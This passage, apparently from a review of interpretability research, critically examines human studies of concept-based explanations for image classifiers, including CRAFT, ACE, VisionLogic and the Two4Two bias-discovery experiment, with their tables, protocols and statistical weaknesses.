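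The tuned model also lost seven percentage points of accuracy. This suggests that clarity and performance are related, though it is only one case and tuning changed several things at once. It may still be possible to improve clarity without losing accuracy, since DINOv3 matched DINOv2's accuracy and had a higher median location score.

However, that difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant in an analysis that accounted for some participants being better at the task and some pictures being easier. The main study's location tests compared clicks without accounting for either, even though each model's clicks came from only about 40 people. Their very small *p*-values may therefore overstate the certainty of some differences, such as ViT-B's lead of about six points over CLIP and DINOv3.

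### Heatmaps as the right answer

The clicking task uses the RISE heatmaps as the correct answer. The table shows the results when Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with maps from another technique, HSIC.

| | RISE | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |

They conclude that the broad order of the models holds. ViT-B stays first, with DINOv2 and SigLIP at the bottom. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The check therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that people find DINOv2's and SigLIP's concepts hard to locate than to the claim that supervised models beat foundation models. The check is imperfect because participants had learned the concepts from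 RISE maps and might have clicked elsewhere after studying HSIC maps.

Both techniques alter the picture, so they show what the concept depends on, which can be outside the area where the unit is active. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, where they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 units on DINOv2. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active on patches all around the animal but not on the animal itself. When the researchers removed the animal, the concept was no longer active. They call concepts like this "Elsewhere" concepts.

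For the fox concept, a map of the active patches would highlight the background, while a masking heatmap like RISE's would highlight the fox. A participant who clicked on the fox in the clicking task would score well. She would be right that the concept depends on the fox, but she might wrongly believe that the unit is active on the fox itself. A participant who understood that the unit responds to the surroundings of a fox would click on the grass and score badly.

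The two studies used different autoencoders, so we can't tell how many of the DINOv2 concepts that participants saw were of this type. Researchers could find out by comparing each heatmap with the unit's activation on each patch, and could then report separately on the concepts where the two disagree.

### CLIP as the judge of descriptions

Plausibility has a similar weakness, because CLIP compares the description with pictures without using the model under study. If a network responds to dark curves, "tyre" may still closely match the squares cut from pictures of vans. CLIP might even score it higher than "dark curve", since tyres appear more often in internet captions. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a proxy with its own biases and can't directly establish whether a description captures the concept. They argue that using the same scorer for all models keeps the biases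 constant.

That argument is weaker for CLIP, because the scorer and one of the six models are both CLIP ViT-B/16. A program may give higher scores to descriptions of concepts from its own activations, a problem the paper doesn't mention. The researchers did rescore the descriptions with six other programs. Each time, ViT-B beat all four foundation models and SigLIP came last. CLIP led the foundation models with the original scorer and three closely related ones, but fell behind both DINO models with a program called BLIP. So the main conclusion about ViT-B doesn't depend on the scorer, though CLIP's lead over DINOv2 and DINOv3 might.

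### The autoencoders, the layer and the pictures

The concepts also depend on the autoencoders, so Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start. Only about half of the concepts from CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the second set, compared with 84% for DINOv2. When they kept only the matched concepts, each model's location score changed by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models.

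The autoencoders also differed in how well they rebuilt the activations, capturing about 72% of the variation for ViT-B and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that this can't explain the results, because poor reconstruction should make concepts less clear, and the supervised models had the poorest reconstruction. But an autoencoder that leaves out more of the activations may leave out the parts that are hardest for people to understand. Across the six models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.76 between reconstruction quality and how well people located the concepts. This possibility is therefore worth testing by training the autoencoders to the same reconstruction quality and comparing the concepts again.

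All the concepts came from the models' last layers, which may have favoured the supervised models. A supervised model's last layer is trained to make labelled classes easy to separate, so its concepts may resemble the categories people use. A foundation model is trained for a different goal, and its clearest concepts might be in earlier layers. The results therefore don't show which model has the most understandable concepts overall.

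The pictures raise the same concern, because the supervised models were trained on ImageNet and the study used ImageNet to train the autoencoders, rank the concepts and choose the test pictures. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. A more ordinary explanation, which they don't consider, is that ViT-B had been trained on these pictures and classes. Repeating the study with pictures from another source would help distinguish the two explanations, as would testing a foundation model before and after training it on ImageNet's labels.

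## Testing whether people can predict the model's output

A participant who can click on every tyre and describe the concept perfectly may still not know whether the classifier will label a picture "police van". Researchers therefore use a prediction test, also called simulatability, to find out whether concepts teach people anything about a classifier's decisions. Participants study pictures together with the classifier's labels and an explanation, then predict the classifier's labels for new pictures.

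Colin and colleagues designed a version of this test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and tried it on heatmaps. Two later papers used it on discovered concepts, each to test its own method.

### The protocol

Each participant works with one classifier and two possible labels. In each session, the participant first studies five pictures with the classifier's labels and, in some groups, explanations. The participant then predicts the classifier's labels for seven new pictures, shown without labels or explanations. The five training pictures remain available during the test, so the score depends less on memory. Over three sessions, each participant studies 15 pictures and makes 21 predictions.

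Colin and colleagues used three scenarios:

- Husky or wolf. The researchers trained a classifier on biased photographs, so it judges by the background (snow or grass) and not by the animal. Participants have to spot the bias.
- Leaves. The classifier separates two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, which the researchers chose because the shape of the leaf doesn't distinguish them. Participants have to notice finer details such as the veins or the edge.
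- Foxes. ResNet50 tells kit foxes from red foxes in ImageNet, a pair it often confuses. Participants have to work out when it goes wrong.

To stop people from scoring well just by naming the animal, the researchers made sure that the classifier misclassified half of the husky, wolf and fox pictures they showed. A participant who always gives the true species then scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. They did not do this for the leaf pictures, because laypeople were unlikely to know the plant families.

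The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Participants had to pass a practice round and a quiz about the instructions. Each test also included a picture from the training phase whose label was still available, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. The analysis covers 723 people, or about 30 in each of eight groups per scenario. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more method costs about $50 per scenario, which is cheap for a human study.

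Six of the eight groups saw heatmaps from different methods. The other two were the baseline group and a control group. The control group saw heatmaps of what stands out to the eye, computed without the classifier, to check whether people concentrate harder when they have something extra to look at. It scored three percentage points below the baseline for husky or wolf, four below for foxes, and about two above for leaves. These differences are too small and inconsistent to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

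### Hiding the explanation during the test

An explanation can reveal the model's output without showing how the model reached it. For example, a method might draw a blue frame around every picture that the classifier labels "police van" and a red frame around every "ambulance". Participants who could see the frames during the test would predict every label correctly without learning how the classifier recognises vans. Colin and colleagues therefore remove the explanations before the test, so participants have to rely on whatever rules they have worked out.

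Discovered concepts are especially prone to this problem because ACE and CRAFT extract them separately for each class. A participant who sees the "police van" concepts beside a new picture can infer the label from which concepts are shown, even if she doesn't understand any of them.

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) showed computer science students a picture with a highlighted area and a rule, such as that the model will answer "space shuttle" as long as the area remains. With this explanation still in view, the students applied the rule to altered copies of the picture. A screening test with a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation checked that they would follow the explanation and not their own intuition. A high score shows that people can read the explanation and that it correctly predicts how the model responds to changes in that picture. They may not have learned anything they could apply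 to a different picture.

### Calculating Utility

Colin and colleagues summarise the results as Utility, the accuracy of the group that studied explanations divided by the accuracy of the baseline group:

Utility = *P*(prediction matches the classifier, with explanations) / *P*(prediction matches the classifier, without explanations).

In the husky-or-wolf task, the participants who studied CRAFT's concepts scored 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% in the three sessions, an average of 94.5%. The baseline group scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. CRAFT's Utility is therefore 94.5/61.6 = 1.53. The 2022 study defines the overall score as the area under a curve of session scores, but the published figures match this simpler calculation.

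The highest possible Utility depends on the baseline group's accuracy. A group that predicted every label correctly would get 1/0.616 = 1.62 for husky or wolf but only 1/0.752 = 1.33 for leaves. A Utility of 1.15 therefore closes about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for husky or wolf, and almost half of it for leaves. Utilities are safer to compare within a scenario than between scenarios, and it is safer to look at the accuracies as well.

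### Concepts compared with heatmaps

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues recruited new participants for three concept groups and reused the earlier study's scores for the baseline, the control and the heatmaps. One group saw ACE's concepts, another saw CRAFT's concepts alone, and a third saw CRAFT's concepts with concept attribution maps. The table gives the average accuracy over the three sessions, with Utility in brackets.

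| What participants studied | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (baseline) | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier (control) | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
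| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

Heatmaps helped in the husky-or-wolf and leaves scenarios, but none helped in the fox scenario. In each of the first two, three of the six methods beat the baseline significantly, but only SmoothGrad did so in both.

CRAFT's result for husky or wolf is the strongest in the table. After only five training pictures, participants who saw both concepts and maps predicted nine out of ten labels, while the baseline group did little better than chance. But most of CRAFT's lead over heatmaps came from combining concepts with maps. With concepts alone, participants averaged 84.8%, about two points above Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method.

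For leaves, CRAFT with maps scored 86.1% and the best heatmap method scored 85.0%. This difference is well within the margin of error for groups of about 30, so there is no reason to think people learned more about the leaves from CRAFT's concepts than from a heatmap.

According to the paper's abstract, CRAFT "significantly improves on two of the three test scenarios", but neither the paper nor its appendix reports a significance test for these scores. The concept groups had 22 to 32 participants each. For husky or wolf, the appendix gives a total of 84 participants, but the groups it lists add up to 76 (32 for CRAFT with maps and 22 for each of the others).

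Even without a significance test, a lead of 33 points over the baseline is not plausibly due to luck. ACE's lead of nine points is much less certain. In the earlier study, Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method, also had a Utility of 1.15 for husky or wolf. Its lead over the baseline was not significant, even though its group was larger than ACE's.

Reusing the old baseline saves money, and Colin and colleagues say an advantage of their design is that researchers can compare a new method with earlier ones. But the two studies recruited workers at different times and by different criteria. The 2022 study required a special qualification or at least 10,000 completed tasks, while the CRAFT study required 5,000. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points, but they could matter for smaller gaps.

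A more serious problem is that the concept groups probably had more pictures to learn from. A concept consists of crops from many pictures that the classifier gave the same label, whereas the baseline group had only the training pictures. If the classifier labels a picture "wolf" whenever it contains snow, a few random crops from "wolf" pictures would also show a lot of snow. A group that saw such random crops would show how much CRAFT's factorisation adds, but the study had no such group.

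### Why concepts may fail on the foxes

With the foxes, participants who studied concepts did worse than the baseline group, which saw none. The group that studied ACE's concepts averaged 47.0% on a choice between two labels. With 31 people giving 21 answers each, the margin of error is about four points, so that score is compatible with guessing. The group's 13-point gap from the baseline is harder to explain by chance.

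CRAFT's 52.2% is weaker evidence of harm. Grad-CAM's group averaged 53.7% in the earlier study, and Colin and colleagues found no significant differences among their eight groups for the foxes. CRAFT's concepts clearly didn't help people predict the labels for the foxes, but they may not have hurt either.

Colin and colleagues think heatmaps fail here because they show only where to look. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether their width or pointedness matters. To test this, the researchers used a program that estimates how similar two images look to people, and compared the highlighted regions of the two classes in each pair. The fox regions were more alike (0.378 to 0.410) than the husky and wolf regions (0.241 to 0.309). The researchers suggest that heatmaps stop being useful above some level of similarity.

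Their results for the leaves are evidence against such a threshold. The regions that Integrated Gradients highlighted there had a similarity of 0.411, slightly higher than any of the fox scores, but its heatmaps still improved predictions significantly (*p* = 0.03).

CRAFT's result also counts against this account. CRAFT is meant to show which visual features the classifier uses, so if people struggled mainly because they lacked that information, it should have helped most with the foxes, but it didn't help at all. Either CRAFT's concepts failed to convey the relevant details, or something else makes the foxes difficult. Fel and colleagues offer no explanation and say only that more work is needed.

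One possible reason is that a concept helps most when its presence alone determines the label. Suppose the classifier labels pictures with snow "wolf" and pictures with grass "husky". A viewer who sees crops of snow for one label and crops of grass for the other can apply that rule to any new picture. The concepts for two species of fox, by contrast, are probably ears, snouts and fur for both. To predict the label for a fox with the ears of one species and the colouring of the other, a participant would need to know which feature affects the classifier's output more, and typical crops don't show that.

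Participants might also have learned from the concepts to recognise the species instead of the classifier's errors. A participant who studies crops of large ears under "kit fox" may become better at spotting real kit foxes. Because the classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, this skill doesn't help in the test and would pull her score towards 50%. The baseline group, which saw no concepts, may have looked for other patterns in the labels.

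This second idea would be easy to check by scoring people separately on the pictures the classifier gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Someone who has learned the species and applies that knowledge consistently might predict 90% of the labels in the first group and 10% in the second. If the groups are the same size, that person scores 50% overall, the same as someone who has learned nothing and guesses every time. Neither study published separate scores, but researchers who use this test should.

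### VisionLogic and a second test of ACE and CRAFT

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same protocol to compare a new method with ACE and CRAFT. The method's concepts, called features in the paper, are individual activations from the layer just before the class scores. For each picture, the method ranks the features by how much they contribute to the predicted class's score, then adds them up one at a time until they reproduce the prediction.

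Suppose a classifier labels a picture "police van". Three features add 5, 3 and 1 to the score for "police van", and 6, 0 and 1 to the score for "ambulance". The first feature alone would give "ambulance", by 6 to 5. Adding the second puts "police van" ahead by 8 to 6, so VisionLogic stops and selects those two features. On ResNet50, a single feature is often enough.

VisionLogic then looks for the part of the picture that each feature depends on. Guided by a heatmap of the feature, it blurs one area after another until the feature falls below a threshold, then draws a box around the area that caused the drop. Blurring is a more direct check than a heatmap, but the boxes can be large. In a sample of 100 pictures, the boxes for ResNet50 covered a median of 46% of the picture. The search found a suitable area for 90% of the features, while a search using randomly placed boxes of similar size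 succeeded for 81%. A box on ResNet50 is therefore often only a rough guide to what the feature responds to.

For the human study, the researchers recruited people on Prolific, another website for paid studies, and kept 465 of them after screening. The five conditions were VisionLogic, ACE, CRAFT, the baseline and a control. They showed all three methods' concepts as boxes on pictures so that differences in display would not determine the result. The training phases had 5, 10 and 15 pictures instead of five each time. The leaf pictures were no longer available, so Geng and colleagues had participants choose between otter and beaver instead.

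The *p*-values in the table come from a test that compares the ranks of the participants' scores. They are already adjusted for the ten possible pairwise comparisons among five groups.

| | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 161 | 114 | 190 |
| Members of the VisionLogic group | 30 | 18 | 35 |
| Average accuracy of the baseline group | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
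| Utility of the control | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Utility of ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Any difference among the five groups | *p* < 0.001 | *p* = 0.009 | *p* = 0.058 |
| VisionLogic against ACE | *p* = 0.024 | *p* = 0.0045 | not significant |
| VisionLogic against CRAFT | *p* < 0.001 | *p* = 0.031 | not significant |
| VisionLogic against the baseline | *p* = 0.030 | *p* = 0.156 | not significant |

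VisionLogic had a higher Utility than ACE and CRAFT in all three scenarios, and the difference was significant in the first two. In the husky or wolf scenario, it also beat the baseline, which is reasonable evidence that its explanations helped people discover the bias.

The result for otter or beaver means less than its small *p*-values suggest. People who studied VisionLogic's concepts did significantly better than people who studied ACE's or CRAFT's, but not significantly better than the baseline group, who studied no concepts. ACE's group scored below the baseline, so a method could beat ACE here without teaching anyone anything. Geng and colleagues accurately report that VisionLogic significantly improves understanding compared with ACE and CRAFT in this scenario, but the comparison with the baseline is more important.

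The scenario also left little room for improvement. With a baseline of 89%, a perfect score would have a Utility of only 1.12. The scores of the 18 people in the VisionLogic group had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, which suggests that nearly all were close to the maximum. A harder pair of animals might have shown clearly whether there was a benefit.

Nobody beat the baseline on the foxes in this study either, but the test was very different. The baseline group averaged 85.7%, compared with 59.9% in the 2022 study. The additional training pictures can't explain the gap, because it was already there after the first five (84.1% compared with 58.8%). If the classifier had been wrong about half of the pictures, people could hardly have reached 84% so quickly without explanations. The most likely reason is that the new test contained fewer classifier errors, although the paper doesn't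 give the proportion. In that case, participants could score well just by recognising the foxes, and the result provides little evidence about whether concepts help people understand a classifier's mistakes.

### Conflicting results for CRAFT

The results for CRAFT differed greatly between the two studies. In the study by Fel and colleagues, CRAFT had a Utility of 1.53 for husky or wolf, with an accuracy of 94.5%. In the study by Geng and colleagues, its Utility was 0.89, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 61%. ACE's Utility fell less, from 1.15 to 1.01, so ACE scored below CRAFT in the first study but above it in the second.

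The way the concepts were displayed could explain part of this. Fel and colleagues gave participants crops and a separate map for each concept. A crop showing only snow makes the rule obvious, but a large box drawn on a photograph may include half of the wolf as well as the snow. Showing boxes for all methods may have favored VisionLogic, which produces boxes anyway. The studies may also have used different photographs, classifiers and CRAFT settings. The published results don't show which of these differences mattered.

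In both papers, the researchers' own method ranked first. All four researchers behind the 2022 protocol also co-authored the CRAFT paper. Researchers who test their own method know it well enough to present it at its best, and may not take the same trouble with a competitor's. This does not imply that anyone acted improperly. The second study independently repeated the test on ACE and CRAFT, but the people who ran it had an interest in those methods doing badly.

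No team without its own method in the comparison appears to have repeated either study. Prediction tests of discovered concepts are rare. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models as stand-in participants, reports that its authors knew of no earlier work applying such tests to concept-based explanations, although the CRAFT paper had done so. A useful repeat would use the original photographs and show each method's concepts in the format its authors chose, with a common format as a second condition. It would also need a new baseline group, recruited at the same time as the other groups.

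Researchers could learn more from such a repeat if they also varied how correct the explanations were. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did this for graphs of measurements over time. The researchers determined in advance which part of each graph a simulated classifier relied on, and gave four groups heatmaps that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. As in the 2022 protocol, participants then predicted the classifier's answers without heatmaps. In a version for discovered concepts, one group might see concepts the classifier relies on, and another might see equally clear concepts that have no effect on its decisions. If both groups predicted equally well, their success would have to come from something other than the content of the concepts.

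### Correct predictions from a wrong rule

A high score in a prediction test shows that people have found a rule that works on the test pictures, but that rule may differ from the classifier's. In the husky or wolf scenario, a participant who has learned "snow means wolf" and one who has learned "a pale picture means wolf" will agree on most photographs but would disagree about a husky on a white sofa. With only 21 predictions per person, a test may not include such a picture unless the researchers look for one.

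Researchers can include a few pictures like the husky on the sofa and report scores on those pictures separately. They can also ask participants directly which attributes the classifier relies on, as Sixt and colleagues did.

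## Testing whether people can find what a model relies on

People can predict a classifier's labels with a rule the classifier doesn't use, so asking them which attributes of the pictures it relies on is a more direct test. In a bias-discovery test, participants judge whether the classifier relies on each attribute, and researchers compare their answers with what it is known to rely on. Establishing this is difficult, because measuring how much a classifier relies on the road under a police van, for example, would need pairs of photographs that differ only in the road, with the same van, light and reflections.

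Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their pictures on a computer, so they could change any attribute without changing the others. They tested whether people learned more about a classifier from discovered concepts than from a plain set of pictures sorted by the classifier's output. People who studied the concepts did much worse and got about two thirds of the answers wrong.

### Peeky and Stretchy

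The pictures show two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended, while the other pair slides inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. A number from 0 to 1 gives the position of the sliding pair. Below 0.48 the animal is always a Peeky, and above 0.52 it is always a Stretchy. Between these values the two are equally likely, so a classifier must use something other than the legs to do better than guessing.

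The program that generates the pictures, Two4Two, also controls the colour of the animal and of the background (both from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's posture and place in the picture. Sixt and colleagues planted two biases:

- Colour. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. Away from that range, colour gradually stopped depending on the animal. Colour therefore helps a classifier in the cases where the legs don't.
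- Shape. Clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly had rounded ones. In the ambiguous range, shape had no connection with the animal, so it gives a classifier no information beyond what the legs provide.

The background and the posture had no connection with the animal at all.

Participants have never seen a Peeky, so they can't rely on what they know about real animals. Researchers had already built datasets with planted biases, but *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier paper on the generator, found none that suited human studies and allowed separate control of each bias. One alternative is to paste objects onto unrelated scenes, but Sixt and colleagues object that the resulting images look artificial and immediately make people suspect the background.

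The dataset is also meant to be difficult for existing explanation methods. A block's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the block can't show which one the model relies on. Many real biases have this property. In a photograph of a face, for example, the same pixels carry information about both race and gender.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Planting a bias in the training pictures doesn't guarantee that a classifier will use it, so Sixt and colleagues tested theirs, which labelled 96.7% of test pictures correctly. They generated pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute and compared the classifier's outputs. Each output is a number, called a logit, that is positive for one animal and negative for the other.

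| Attribute | Label changed | Median change in logit | *R*² | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 | Relevant |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 | Relevant |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 | Relevant |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 | Irrelevant |
| Posture: rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 | Irrelevant |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 | Irrelevant |

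The *R*² column gives the share of the variation in the logit changes explained by a straight-line fit on the changes in the attribute. A high value means changing the attribute shifts the output in a consistent direction.

The legs and the colour clearly matter, but the case for shape is weaker. Changing the shape altered the label only slightly more often than changing the animal's posture by bending it, and the median effect on the logit was smaller. Shape counts as relevant because rounder blocks tend to push the output in the same direction, whereas bending the animal has no consistent direction. "Relevant" in the answer key therefore means having a consistent effect. But participants were asked "How relevant is" the attribute "for the system?", and they could reasonably have judged posture relevant because it sometimes changes the label.

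A straight-line fit can also miss a real pattern. The yaw angle covers a full circle, so *R*² could be close to zero even if the classifier were less certain about every animal seen from the side. The answer for posture is therefore the least reliable of the five.

### Three displays of one classifier

In the main study, each participant saw one of three displays, all based on the same classifier and laid out as ten rows of five pictures.

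The baseline group saw ordinary pictures sorted into columns by logit, from "very certain" for Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" for Stretchy. Each column covered a fifth of the logit values. Participants could check whether colour mattered by comparing the two ends of the grid.

The concept group saw concepts from an adapted version of ICE. Sixt and colleagues took the activations at layer 342 of 641, where each feature map has 8 by 8 positions, and factorised them into ten concepts. They kept the five that correlated most strongly with the logit. They showed each concept in two rows of pictures and highlighted the regions that expressed it.

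The third group saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the classifier to give a different output. The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can also run backwards to turn activations into a picture. Its logit is **w**·**z** + *b*, where **z** is the list of activations for the picture and **w** and *b* are learned. Adding α**w** to **z** changes the logit by α**w**·**w**, so the researchers could choose α to reach any logit.

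If **w** = (2, 1), *b* = 0 and **z** = (1, −1), the logit is 1. Setting α to −1 changes the activations to (−1, −2) and lowers the logit by **w**·**w** = 5, to −4. The network then runs backwards to produce the picture that corresponds to the new activations. Each row of the display showed one animal changing in this way across the five columns.

Before seeing their display, participants watched three short videos, one about the two animals, one about machine learning and bias, and one about how to use their kind of explanation. They had to pass a comprehension test after each video. They then rated the legs, colour, background, shape and posture as relevant or irrelevant and gave a written reason for each answer. A participant who guessed would score 50% on average.

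Sixt and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected counterfactuals to beat the baseline because they isolate the attributes that change, and concepts to do worse than the baseline because highlighting can't separate attributes that overlap. A preliminary study with 43 participants had confirmed that the baseline left room for improvement. Only 49% recognised that colour was relevant, while 86% recognised that the legs were.

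### Results for the five attributes

The main study collected 240 responses, of which 192 remained after exclusions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| All attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
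| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

The paper's text gives the overall score for concepts as 31.7%, but its table gives 32.2%, which matches the average of the five attribute scores. Either way, the concept group scored almost 50 points below the baseline (*p* < 0.001). Counterfactuals and the baseline did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.441).

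Scores varied between groups that saw the same kind of display. The baseline participants in the preliminary study averaged 73.4%, about seven points less than those in the main study. On shape, they scored 74.4%, compared with 93.0% in the main study. This variation is a good reason to ignore small differences between groups, but it can't explain a gap of nearly 50 points.

Doubt about the right answer for posture doesn't explain the gap either. If we count posture as relevant, the baseline falls to 72.7% and the concept group rises only to 39.3%.

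### Why the concept group was not guessing

On the background question, 11 of the 59 people in the concept group answered correctly. If they had all guessed by tossing a coin, about 30 would have been right, and the probability of 11 or fewer would be less than one in a million. The other 48 people (81.4%) said that an attribute with almost no consistent effect on the classifier was relevant.

On average, the concept group called the three relevant attributes (legs, colour and shape) relevant only 37% of the time, and the two irrelevant ones 75% of the time. For the baseline group, the figures were 79% and 17%. A habit of answering "relevant" to everything doesn't explain the concept group's results, because it would also have produced high scores for the three relevant attributes. The concept group was wrong so often that reversing all its answers would have given a score of 67.8%.

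The most surprising failure was on the legs. Participants had just learned from a video that leg position distinguishes the two animals, so even without an explanation, they could reasonably have assumed that a classifier trained to tell the animals apart uses the legs. Yet 32 of the 59 people called the legs irrelevant. On its own, that result is compatible with guessing, but it suggests that the concepts led some people to reject the obvious answer.

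### What participants expected from highlighting

A common mistake, which Sixt and colleagues found in 38 participants' written reasons, was to expect highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and in every picture. One person rejected the legs as a relevant feature because "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted", rather than just the legs and the nearest part of the spine.

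Another participant noticed rows in which only the animal was highlighted and concluded that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". The participant read the display correctly but had no way to choose among the three attributes. Even a perfect heatmap of the animal would not have distinguished them.

Many participants also counted how often they saw evidence for an attribute: 35 people gave this as a reason, 20 of them in the concept group. Counting works in the baseline grid, where a cube in a Peeky column is evidence about the classifier. In the concept display, however, a highlighted region may include things unrelated to the concept. With only 8 by 8 positions, a highlight on a leg will easily spill onto the background, and a person who counts highlighted background will find plenty of it. This could explain the 81.4%, although the paper doesn't test it.

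The tutorial may have encouraged these expectations. The researchers used idealised explanations of different biases in the videos to avoid giving away the answers. If the highlighting in those examples was cleaner than in the real concepts, participants would have learned to expect clearer concepts than they saw in the study. A tutorial with real concepts from another classifier would avoid this.

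Some people in all three groups made a different mistake, which mainly affected colour. They expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture, so a few blue Stretchies were enough to convince them that colour was irrelevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others correctly reasoned that Peekies were more likely to be blue, even if some were not.

### Objections to the test of concepts

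Sixt and colleagues used a version of ICE without the method's main constraint, that the factors can't be negative, because the invertible network's activations include negative numbers. The concepts in this version can cancel one another out, which makes them harder to read as parts of a picture.

An unconstrained factorisation is also closely related to PCA, and people had matched PCA's concepts to regions far less often than ICE's. So we can't assume that ordinary ICE or CRAFT concepts would have misled people as badly.

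The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the output. Even the best five of the ten had correlations with the logit of just 0.21 to 0.34, so each on its own could account for only 4% to 12% of its variation. A participant might have understood all five perfectly and still not have known why the classifier chose one animal over the other.

The choice of network probably made this worse. It was trained partly to produce realistic pictures when run backwards, so it had to retain details that don't affect the label. In an appendix, Sixt and colleagues report how far the activations that feed the classifier move when one attribute changes. The distance was 60.3 for the background and 68.9 for bending, but only 53.8 for the animal's colour. A factorisation fitted to reconstruct such activations should therefore be at least as likely to represent the background as the colour. An ordinary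 classifier, which doesn't have to reproduce its input, might discard more of the background.

The researchers tested concepts from only one layer, which they chose as a compromise between a detailed map and high-level information. A later layer, such as the last convolutional layer that ICE normally uses, might have given concepts more strongly connected to the output, though probably with even coarser highlighting.

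With Two4Two, researchers could check what each concept represents by changing one attribute at a time and recording the concept's activation, but the paper doesn't report this check. If none of the five concepts responded to colour, no participant could have learned about colour from them, however good the display. If some did respond, the problem would be how people read the concepts. The below-chance scores show that people misread something, but they don't measure how much useful information the concepts contained.

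The display put the concept group at another disadvantage, because the other two groups could see the classifier's output in the column headings, while the concept rows had no such labels. Sixt and colleagues considered labelling them "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy", but the correlations were so weak that the "more Peeky" rows would have contained some Stretchies. They argue that leaving out the labels gave concepts a fair chance, because participants rated each attribute's relevance for the classifier as a whole.

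That is a reasonable defence of the layout, but it means the study tested concepts as a replacement for the outputs, while someone auditing a real classifier would have both. A fourth group with the sorted pictures and the concepts, each filling half of the 50 places, would have shown whether concepts add anything to the outputs or distract from them.

Results on coloured blocks also may not apply to photographs. The researchers answer that a method that does badly on Two4Two would probably do badly on any natural pictures with overlapping attributes. Their argument seems right for a bias such as skin colour in photographs of faces, but it doesn't cover biases found in a separate part of the picture, such as the snow behind the wolves, which CRAFT's concepts helped people to find. Photographs also contain things people can name, whereas every Two4Two picture shows the same eight blocks, so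 the examples of one concept may look much like those of another.

Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that other biases might be easier or harder to see, and they leave the best display for each method to future research. These objections limit the result to one adaptation of one method. The size of the failure still matters, because people had no warning that the concepts were misleading them. An engineer who adapts a published method to an unusual network, as researchers often have to, could be misled in the same way.

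### Counterfactual images as an alternative

Counterfactuals avoid the problem of overlapping attributes, because a block can visibly change colour while keeping its shape. All 62 people who saw counterfactuals recognised that the legs mattered, and 82.3% recognised the colour bias, compared with 59.2% in the baseline group. Both differences from the baseline were significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* < 0.001 and *p* = 0.033). The comparisons by attribute were not in the registered plan, so they are weaker evidence than the overall comparison, which found no difference.

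Participants did better on legs and colour with counterfactuals than with the baseline, but worse on the background, where they scored 79.0% against 95.8% (*p* = 0.033). The background changed slightly in the counterfactual images. Of the 21 people who wrote that they noticed a change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and nine thought the change was too small to matter. Another 29 saw no change and called the background irrelevant.

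Sixt and colleagues measured these changes by training a second network to estimate the attributes from a picture. Along a row of counterfactuals, the legs' position changed by 0.662 on average, the shape by 0.624, the colour by 0.440 and the background by only 0.045. Participants were right that the background changed, but they could not tell from the images how large a change had to be to count.

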